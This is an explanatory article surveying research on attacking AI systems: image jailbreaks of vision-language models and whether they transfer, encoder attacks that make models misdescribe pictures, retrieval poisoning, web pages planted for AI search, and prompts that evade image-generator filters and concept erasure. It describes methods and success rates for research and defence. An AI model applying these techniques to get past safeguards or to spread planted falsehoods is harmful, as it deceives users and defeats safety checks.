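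By altering images, Carlini and colleagues got every model they tested to produce the toxic words in every trial, within 500 rounds. LLaVA needed changes only about a fifth to a third as large as the other models did, although all of them have a similar design. The researchers conjectured that a better search would also break text-only models, and GCG largely confirmed this later that year.

The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it contained the chosen words, which is a low standard for success. When an attacked model explained how to get away with murder, its advice was poor, and they attributed this to the model's limited ability.

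Hidden noise is fragile, though. Qi and colleagues tested a defence called DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to restore a clean version. MiniGPT-4 continued provocative prompts with toxic text 34.8% of the time when given an ordinary picture and 53.6% when given one altered by up to 16/255. Applying DiffPure to the altered picture at a medium noise level lowered the rate to 37.5%. The researchers cautioned that an attack adapted to the defence might get around it.

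### Requests written or drawn in the picture

*FigStep* (2023) describes an attack that puts a harmful request into a picture as an unfinished list, then uses a harmless typed prompt to ask the model to complete the list. The model can read the request because its makers trained it to read text in pictures. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights, but does need a new picture for every request. A defence that cleans up noise would probably do little against this attack, because the writing is large and legible.

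How well this works depends heavily on the target. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried it on five open models and found an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 40.6% for the same requests without an attack. On one of the five, a version of LLaVA, the attack lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 47.9%. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, tried it on commercial models and had people judge the replies. It succeeded 2.5% of the time on GPT-4.1, 5% on GPT-4o, 10% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% on Grok-2 Vision. Commercial products often have safety classifiers around the model, which may explain some of the difference.

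Other attacks split a harmful instruction between the picture and the prompt, or hide it in a collage that distracts the model. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that use the picture to set up a realistic harmful situation, and others that spread cues across the frames of a video. A developer could have a program read any text in a picture and screen it like typed text, but this would miss a request whose parts become harmful only when the model combines them.

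Automated judges can greatly overstate how often these attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues tested an attack called HIMRD, which splits the attacker's instruction between the image and the text. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked 56.3% of the replies as harmful, but human judges found that only 22.4% did what the attacker had asked.

### Does an image made on one model work on another?

Hidden-noise attacks need gradients, so a company that keeps its weights private is exposed to them mainly through transfer, in which an image computed on one model also works on another. Early evidence suggested that transfer would be easy. Noise carries over between image classifiers, and GCG suffixes had carried over to commercial chatbots. Qi and colleagues had also seen some transfer among three open models. A picture computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5%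 on a close relative, InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. But Qi and colleagues reported only the best of four pictures for each pair of models, and they measured toxic language, which is easier to produce than a useful answer to a harmful request.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image attacks on more than 40 open models. They optimised pictures to make a model give specific, helpful answers to harmful prompts, and used Claude 3 Opus to score whether the replies were both harmful and helpful. Every picture worked on the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 rounds of optimisation, and for a wide range of requests. Almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models had the same encoder or the same language model.

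They then computed each picture on a group of eight models at once. Breaking all eight took about as many rounds as breaking one, but each picture still failed on every model outside its group.

Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. Four models had the same starting weights and differed only in how much extra training data they had seen. An image computed on one of them raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed after a model's first pass through the training data raised its score after the third pass to only about 40%, from about 30% with no attack. Images computed on a group of eight near-copies worked almost perfectly on a ninth, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

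Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that images can vary in too many ways. Their images could take roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ forms, enough for the program to find one that exploits the quirks of eight particular models without finding a weakness they share with others. If so, tighter constraints might help the program find a shared weakness. They noted that transferable attacks might still exist.

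Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, put the failure down to the projector. Their argument starts with a toy network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the input and $w$ turns it into an output. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^T w$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input harms both equally. But suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the internal representation. The effect is $w \cdot \delta$ on the first network and $w \cdot (Q\delta)$ on the second. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second that averages zero, with a typical size, relative to the first, of

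$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, a common width for a language model, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text behaves like an input, while a picture, though also an input, behaves like a change to the model's internal representation. A picture reaches the language model as numbers from a projector that each developer trains separately. Among the models they compared, no two had similar representations of the same pictures just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised those numbers directly, the attack did transfer. Text suffixes computed on two vision-language models also transferred, working up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models but never on others.

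Real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the experiments covered only models with a projector. If the explanation is right, though, opaque internals offer some protection. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer less easily when they use a poorly understood type of input that each model represents in its own way. They also point to evidence that representations become more alike as models grow, which would weaken that protection.

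### Later reports of transfer

Several later papers do report transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) computed single images that worked for up to 93% of requests on some models. They also reported transfer to unfamiliar architectures after optimising on several models at once, a strategy that had failed for Schaeffer and colleagues.

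Cui and colleagues' method, UltraBreak, follows the suggestion about constraints and uses only one open model, Qwen2-VL. In each round, the program rotates, resizes and moves the altered patch at random, so the pattern has to work in many positions. It also penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting pattern is visible and contains shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues think it transfers to other models because many models learn to recognise text.

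They also relaxed the target. The usual loss rewards one exact sequence of words, but UltraBreak rewards a reply with a similar meaning:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)\big)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of the model's numerical representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The term $e_t$ is a weighted mix of the representations of the current and later target tokens. The loss is small when $\mu_t$ and $e_t$ point in nearly the same direction, so the model can achieve a small loss with words that differ from the target. Cui and colleagues found that this loss made the search much smoother.

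On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, one picture raised the average success rate on five other open models from 6.0% to 52.2%. On three small commercial models, tested without the most harmful requests, the average rose by about 12 percentage points, from 20.0% to 32.3%. On Claude 3 Haiku, it rose from 6% to 16%.

UltraBreak also adds a fixed instruction to the typed prompt telling the model how to begin its reply, so the picture does not account for all of the attack's success. When Cui and colleagues removed the picture and kept the instruction, the average success rate on AdvBench across four of the open models fell from 57.6% to 25.5%. Most of the effect came from the picture, except on LLaVA, where the text alone succeeded 91% of the time.

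The Multi-Faceted Attack, which Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines a picture with two text techniques. The prompt wraps the request in an innocent-looking task, and a computed string misleads the classifiers that screen requests and replies. The program computes the picture by projected gradient descent, but it ignores the model's eventual reply. It tries to make the converted picture resemble a malicious instruction $p$, by maximising

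$$\cos\big(h(\tau(x)),\, E(p)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the encoder, $h$ the projector and $E(p)$ the numerical representation of the instruction. This takes less computing, because the program never has to run the full language model.

When the attack used all three parts, human judges counted 58.5% of attempts as successful across 17 models. The paper reports 52.8% for the nine commercial models, although the figures in its results table average 52.2%. These rates are weak evidence of whether an altered image made for one model works on others, because the text techniques accounted for much of the success. GPTFuzzer, a text-only attack, averaged 54.3% on the models where the researchers could run it. However, it failed completely on GPT-4.1, where the combined attack succeeded 20% of the time.

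In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Yang and colleagues used MiniGPT-4's encoder to compute one picture, then used that picture alone against six open models, including MiniGPT-4. The average success rate rose from 17.5% to 59.6%, or from 14.5% to 53.5% excluding MiniGPT-4. The effect varied a lot between models. The rate rose from 25% to 85% on mPLUG-Owl2 but only from 10% to 17.5% on Llama 3.2.

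### Do the results conflict?

Findings on whether altered images transfer between models differ mostly because the methods differ. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised pixels without constraints to produce exact answers, and the resulting images worked only on their original targets. Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested older methods for comparison. One of these, UMK, succeeded 97.8% of the time on the model it was computed on and 20.0% on the others, which is lower than the rate with no attack. When they removed the constraints from UltraBreak, it did better on its original target and worse elsewhere. The failures were real, but they came from the standard method and do not show that images cannot transfer.

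It is less clear whether sharing an encoder helps an altered image work on other models. Yang and colleagues believe that their image transfers because many models represent images in similar ways, so an image that fools one encoder often fools others. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found no benefit even when two models had exactly the same encoder. This may be because they optimised their images through the whole model, so the images could exploit quirks of the projector or the language model, while Yang and colleagues targeted the encoder's output. But Yang and colleagues also went through a projector, and Gupta and colleagues found that projector outputs differ from model to model. A proper test would run the encoder attack on matched sets of models with and without a shared encoder, which the six-model experiment did not do.

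The commercial models in both sets of tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are not reliable estimates for current products. Researchers are still looking for stronger attacks. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), for example, seeks universal and transferable jailbreaks of multimodal models.

### Weak points in the architecture

Most research on attacks against multimodal models involves images or video, which feature in 58 of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated. Only nine of the works cover audio, and 21 aim mainly at getting past safety measures. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and managed to publish, so they do not measure how dangerous images are compared with other inputs, such as audio.

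The survey is more useful on the models' weaknesses. A model that combines a picture with text can misjudge the combination when each part is harmless on its own. The model matches pictures to words by representing both in a shared numerical space, so an attacker can build a picture that matches an unrelated phrase, as Yang and colleagues did with their malicious instruction. Some models also rely too heavily on typed text, so they may not properly check what the picture adds.

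Reused parts matter most when a company withholds access to its model. The company can keep its language model secret but build on a public encoder, which gives an attacker white-box access to part of the product. Jain and colleagues count this partial knowledge as grey-box access, which four of the 65 works assume. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial model is exposed this way, because companies may not disclose which encoder they use. When Yang and colleagues tested their picture on its own, they used only open models, so it is still unclear how much a public encoder would help someone attack a closed one.

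## How are models led to state falsehoods?

Some attackers want a model to mislead its users rather than produce forbidden content. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, and an army might want an enemy's vision system to report a tank as an ambulance. Jain and colleagues count 20 studies of multimodal models that mainly try to make the output wrong, nearly as many as try to get past safety measures.

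Unlike most jailbreakers, someone who wants to spread a falsehood has to deceive the user as well as the model, so the picture or document that carries the attack has to look ordinary.

### Giving one picture the encoding of another

An image encoder turns pictures with similar content into similar lists of numbers. To make a model see an ambulance in a photograph of a tank, the attacker runs a photograph of an ambulance through the encoder and records the result. A program then adjusts the tank's pixels, by projected gradient descent or something close to it, until the tank's encoding resembles the ambulance's. If $f$ is the encoder and $D$ measures the distance between two encodings, the program looks for

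$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; D\big(f(x_{\text{tank}}+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{ambulance}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The language model receives only the encoder's output, so it describes the ambulance as fluently as it would a real one, with no sign of doubt in its reply.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) carried out this attack on four open models with white-box access to their encoders. The encoder makes up only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters, so the search takes little compute. When they changed each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, one model, Granite-Vision, described a tank as an ambulance.

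They then paired 1,000 photographs with random targets, so a typical attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. At the same limit, Granite-Vision described the target in 41% of cases, FastVLM in 26%, Qwen2.5-VL in 9% and Phi-3.5-Vision in 2%. Attacks meant only to stop a model from describing the original picture correctly succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four. This standard is much easier to meet, because an attack counted as a success if a small judging model considered the new description different from the original one.

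Making a model give a wrong answer is far easier than making it give a particular wrong answer, and published success rates do not always separate the two. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the 60% to 80% success rates often reported for universal image attacks combine cases where the output changed with cases where the attacker's chosen content appeared. A changed output is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a tank, but not for one who wants to plant a particular story.

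### False descriptions from commercial models

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial models with pictures computed on three open encoders, without querying the commercial models during the search. They had noticed that the changes in failed attacks looked like uniform noise, with no recognisable detail. Their method, M-Attack, therefore runs for 300 rounds, each time taking a random crop of at least half the altered picture and enlarging it to full size. It then adjusts the picture to move the crop's encoding towards the target's. Because every crop has to resemble the target, this builds recognisable details into many parts of the picture.

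The table gives the percentage of 100 pictures on which the attack succeeded, by the largest change allowed to any colour value.

| Largest change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 |

These rates are high for an attack that transfers blindly, but the standard for success is loose. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. The models usually reported something from the target scene, but seldom all of it. Li and colleagues also gave each target a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and the description matched all of them only 13% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini and 3% on Claude, even at the largest limit.

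The attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning did not help because o1 reasons only in text, after its vision component has already made the mistake.

These pictures transfer between models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks almost never do. The most likely reason is that a jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request, which may depend on the quirks of one model, while a false description only requires the vision component to misidentify an object. Developers train all these components to recognise much the same objects. Overfitting is a problem for both attacks, however. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures without cropping, the encodings matched the target most closely on the open encoders, but the attack transferred worst.

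In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (October 2026) reran M-Attack on newer models with the 16/255 limit and a larger set of encoders. It succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, VISTA, first covers random parts of the picture and asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, about the picture, then concentrates its changes on the regions that most affect the answers. Still without querying the target, VISTA succeeded 93%, 81% and 64% of the time on the same three models. With 121 queries to the target for each picture, the rate on Claude rose to 70%. It fell to 19% when the researchers removed the step that locates sensitive regions.

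So Claude's low rate under M-Attack was partly due to a poor choice of where to alter the picture. But M-Attack did better than VISTA on GPT-5, whose descriptions matched at least two of three keywords 63% of the time under M-Attack, compared with 35% under VISTA without queries. People checked 300 of the automatic judgements and agreed with 93.7% of them, so the similarity scores are reasonably reliable, if lenient.

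An attacker can also use a change that people can see but have no reason to suspect. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) tests a logo designed for clothing on open models, using ordinary and infrared pictures. The researchers optimised the logo to cause wrong classifications, then reused the same pictures for captioning. On average, captions described the chosen object as a real part of the scene for 30% of the ordinary pictures and 41% of the infrared ones. Captions that only mentioned a printed design did not count.

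### Adversarial illusions

Some encoders place sounds in the same numerical space as words and pictures, so that a photograph of a dog also lies near a recording of barking. Developers build classifiers, search tools and generators on these encoders. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *adversarial illusion* in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* for a picture or sound that seems normal to a person but lies next to an unrelated text in that space. The attacker needs only a sentence stating the falsehood, not a picture of it, and does not have to know what the encoder's output will be used for.

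The attack can make a photograph match a wrong label more closely than an unaltered photograph matches its correct one. In ImageBind, an open encoder from Meta, photographs and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, where 1 means that the encodings point in the same direction. After changes of up to 16/255, a photograph and a randomly chosen wrong label had a similarity of 0.96. A classifier that picks the nearest label then chose the wrong one every time. Even changes of 1/255 worked 93% of the time.

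Those results assume white-box access. Zhang and colleagues also tested three weaker kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with only a similar open encoder got illusions to transfer to ImageBind 100% of the time, but hardly ever to encoders with a different architecture. Illusions computed on two architectures at once worked on ImageBind 100% of the time and on AudioCLIP 90%, though only on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, not the finished one.
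- An attacker who could only query the encoder succeeded at least 98% of the time on both.
- An attacker who computed illusions on open encoders and then refined them by querying the target fooled Titan, a closed encoder from Amazon, 42% of the time. Only 3% of the illusions had worked before the refinement.

The attack on Titan took roughly 18,000 queries per picture, which cost about $1.08 at Amazon's prices. A company might well notice that many queries from one customer.

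The researchers also aligned thermal images of street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun". A language model connected to ImageBind then described something unsafe in about two-thirds of cases, but never for the original images. Someone could use the same method to hide a danger from an automated monitor.

Compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. But the rates rose to 88% and 94% once the attackers included an approximation of JPEG compression in their search.

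### Invented details in medical questions

With text, an attacker may only need to state the falsehood as if it were already known. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted how often each model treated the invented detail as real.

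The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. The models often accepted the detail and went on to explain what the nonexistent test or sign meant. In a second round, the researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt. Omar said such small safeguards can make a big difference, but Medical Economics (2025) reports that even the best of them did not eliminate the errors.

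The study measures how easily a model accepts a false premise, which could come from a typing mistake, a patient's false belief or a malicious edit. It doesn't show that anyone is attacking doctors this way. It also treats all acceptances alike. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to simple error counts in medicine because a clinician who relies on an invented treatment protocol may act differently from one who relies on an invented citation.

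Much the same team planted falsehoods in more realistic documents for a larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit and used 300 short cases written by physicians. They varied the wording from neutral to emotional. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports more than a million prompts to nine models, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 3.4 million prompts to 20 models.

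One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models repeated this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's style affects these models' responses more than its accuracy does. If so, an attacker needs little more than the ability to imitate a discharge note. Planted instructions can do even more damage. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that prompt injections, some of which included fake research, produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations.

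### Planting documents for a model to find

Many chatbots look things up before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The system holds a database of texts, and an encoder turns the user's question $Q$ and each text $T$ into lists of numbers. The system scores every text by its similarity to the question,

$$S(Q,T) = \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

and copies the few highest-scoring texts into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them. RAG reduces hallucination and gives a model access to recent information, but it also means that anyone who can add to the database can influence the answers.

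In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a planted text to work. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". The text must score high enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must lead the model to give the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that simply repeats the question would score very high but would not supply an answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to make the false claim.

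By planting five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts, an attacker made a language model give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The attacker could not read the database or query either the language model or the retriever. A large database gives little protection because the model reads only the top few results, and five well-matched texts can crowd out the genuine ones.

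The attack is limited because the attacker has to prepare texts for each question and guess roughly how people will phrase it. A web search engine is also harder to influence than this database, since it can consider a page's reputation as well as its similarity to the question. But many databases are open to outsiders. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

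Detectors can find the stray commands in a prompt injection with few false alarms, but a planted text of this kind contains a false claim, which looks like everything else in the database. The researchers also tried rephrasing the question and filtering out texts with high perplexity, but neither was an adequate defence.

### Web pages written for AI search

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that getting models to repeat a falsehood from the open web can take little effort. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking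 I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

In his article, which SoylentNews reposted, Germain also says he reviewed dozens of examples of people using such pages to promote businesses or spread misinformation. Google replied that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam and that it is working on the problem. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools.

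The hot-dog page had an advantage because nobody else had written about its subject. Search specialists call this a *data void*. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* explains that a chatbot then has little to check an unreliable page against. Data voids are not rare. Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the method is less dependable outside such gaps. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. But the method can also work on crowded subjects. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who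 invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

Companies also worry about rivals. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, one consultant said that a competitor may not be able to remove a brand from ChatGPT's answers but could damage the brand's reputation with false reviews.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

Models also state falsehoods when nobody is trying to mislead them. *A roadmap for medical large language models* defines hallucination as content that seems plausible but is wrong, unsupported by evidence or inconsistent with established knowledge. A poisoned answer can also fit this definition, but an attacker chose the falsehood and arranged for the model to repeat it.

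A low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how a model will answer the one question an attacker has prepared for, and an attacker can keep revising a page until it misleads the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment in which researchers tampered with a model's training data rather than the pages it retrieves. They replaced 0.001% of the data with medical misinformation. Harmful replies to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same.

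Models can also repeat falsehoods that nobody planned. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, search-marketing specialist Lily Ray describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news and reading about a September 2025 Google update that never happened. She reports that both cited sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Her theory is that one model invents a detail, automated sites copy it, and other models then treat the copies as confirmation. The falsehood spread through the same weakness that an attacker would use. Reducing hallucination in the model itself would not fix this, because the model was accurately reporting bad sources.

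### What the reader and the filters can see

A safety classifier can detect a jailbreak from the harmful material in the reply. But when an attack makes a model say falsely that a picture shows an ambulance, the attacker has no refusal to overcome, and the reply contains no forbidden word for a filter to catch. The same sentence is harmless and true in other conversations, so a filter would have to identify what is in the picture to know when to block it.

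The reader is often no better able than the model to spot a falsehood. Some chatbots search the web for certain questions and answer others from training, and Germain notes that it isn't always clear when they are searching. A blind person using an app that describes pictures aloud can't compare an altered photograph with its description, as a sighted person could, and an automated monitor may run with nobody watching.

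Part of the opacity comes from withheld access. Outsiders cannot inspect how a search product ranks pages, so they can't easily tell why three products repeated the hot-dog story and Claude did not, or check Google's figure of 99%. Publishing the ranking rules would help them do both, but it would also help people who write pages to plant false stories.

Opaque internals also contribute, because a user cannot see whether an answer came from a retrieved page, from training or from both. Better tools might reveal the source. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoned retrieval from the language model's activations. But tracing the hot-dog answer to Germain's website would not show that the championship was invented, since the model relied on the page it found, as its developer intended. Interpretability can help more with altered pictures, because the fault is in the model's encoding, which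 conflicts with what anyone can see in the picture.

### How far citations and checks help

AI search tools can cite their sources, so readers can see where an answer came from without understanding the model. Ray caught the false update by following Perplexity's citations, but she was already suspicious because she knew Google had not named such updates for years. Most readers would not have known that, and few would have checked the sources. Digiday mentions a study in which only 8% of people double-checked facts in AI search answers. A citation can also make a falsehood more convincing. In the October 2026 experiment, the attackers' goal was to get the tools to cite the invented concept.

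Software can check every answer, which people will not do. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that one medical system reduced its hallucination rate from about 10% to 3% by verifying its output through web searches, although answers took three to five times as long. Those were errors the system made without being attacked. If an attacker has planted pages on the subject, the search may find the same pages and confirm the falsehood.

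A reference source that outsiders cannot edit avoids this problem. In the experiment on poisoned training data, the researchers compared the model's replies with a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical facts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful replies, and 81.3% of the replies it flagged were harmful. It needed no access to the model's internals. But someone has to compile the facts beforehand, which is feasible for drug interactions but much less so for deodorant recommendations or last week's news.

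## How are image generators made to produce blocked content?

An image generator's text encoder converts a prompt into numbers, and the generator draws from those numbers, while many safeguards look for suspicious words. An attacker can therefore search for other wording that produces the same picture. Developers have also tried to train forbidden subjects out of the model, but it can often still draw them.

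### From noise to picture

Most published attacks target diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) explains that developers train these models by adding random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of dozens of steps, the network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it, until a picture appears.

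The prompt steers each step. The network makes one prediction with the encoded prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, give the formula as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

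Here $z_t$ is the compressed, noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction. The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The network receives only $c$, not the words of the prompt.

### Filters, guidance and erasure

Companies do not disclose exactly how they screen requests, but *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) outlines a typical setup. One filter checks the prompt for banned words, a second is meant to assess the prompt's meaning, and a third checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, came with a filter that compares each picture with 17 unsafe concepts. Outsiders had to reverse-engineer the list of concepts.

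A developer can also intervene while the model is generating an image. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a term that points towards unsafe content, so each step moves the image away from it. The strength of this guidance is hard to set. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak guidance fails to remove the unsafe content, while strong guidance also suppresses harmless features and spoils the image.

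*Concept erasure* usually changes the model's weights. The safest course might be to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data, but filters for training data miss many of them, and retraining a large model is expensive. Erasure is a cheaper repair to a finished model. In a well-known method called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the developer trains the network so that its prediction for a forbidden concept $c$ becomes

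$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original network and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so naming the concept now pushes the picture away from it. Another method, Unified Concept Editing or UCE, directly edits the layers through which the encoded prompt influences the picture.

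### Different words, same picture

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to find replacements for the words that trigger a filter. The program picks a replacement, often a nonsense word, and sends the new prompt to the generator. It receives a penalty if the filter blocks the prompt and a reward if a picture comes back, and the reward is larger the more the picture resembles the original request. The attacker needs only black-box access to the generator and a text encoder on their own computer.

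The researchers tested the attack in 2023 on Stable Diffusion with six filters, including one that blocked cats and dogs, which let them show results without offensive pictures. On average the attack got past the filters 96.37% of the time. On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose filter they could not inspect, it succeeded 57.15% of the time and needed about 24 queries per prompt.

The attack also beat filters that check the finished picture instead of the wording of the request. These filters block pictures that score above a cut-off, so the attacker can keep trying until one scores just below it. Stable Diffusion's own filter, which counts anything above 0.5 as unsafe, gave the original requests an average of 0.546 and the successful attacks 0.441. The pictures from the successful attacks still matched the original requests almost as well as unfiltered pictures did.

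Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, prepared their attack without querying the target at all. They collected pairs of prompts that differed only in a concept such as violence, encoded both and averaged the differences:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

The result $\hat{c}$ is a direction in the encoder's space that represents the concept. The researchers added a multiple of it to the encoding of an ordinary prompt, then searched for a string of tokens whose encoding was close to the sum. The string need not contain any word people associate with the concept.

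They tested the attack on 95 prompts against several safeguards for Stable Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity. In the last column, a prompt counts if any of three versions of the attack worked.

| Safeguard | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| ESD | 12.6 | 35.8 | 55.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 2.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 |
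| ESD and a picture filter | 5.3 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion and a picture filter | 2.1 | 7.4 | 15.8 |

Combining safeguards clearly helped against nudity but did little against violence, where adding the filter to ESD lowered the attack's success rate from 54.0% to 49.2%.

The researchers also got Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and two other online services to produce blocked images, but the computed prompts alone were not enough. They had to change an average of 37 tokens per prompt on Midjourney and 45 on DALL·E 2 for nudity, and 5 and 36 for violence. They attribute DALL·E 2's resistance partly to OpenAI having removed adult content from its training data.

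### Has success fallen?

The older attacks do worse on current products. In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran SneakyPrompt against OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and reported success rates of 13% and 15% on two standard sets of harmful requests. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested seven recent generators, including two of Google's Nano Banana models and GPT Image 1.5. On one set of requests, SneakyPrompt succeeded 28% to 38% of the time, at most six percentage points more than asking directly.

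Newer attacks can still get past the new generators by exploiting their ability to write legible text, which the old models could hardly do. Xie and colleagues asked for posters and documents containing harmful instructions. None of the requests succeeded on GPT-Image-2 when sent directly. Their program, which disguises the request and varies the layout of the text, succeeded on 95% and 97% of them. It succeeded on at least 91% on Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, and needed fewer than three rounds of search on average. GPT-5 judged the results, and people who reviewed its judgements agreed with more than 95% of them.

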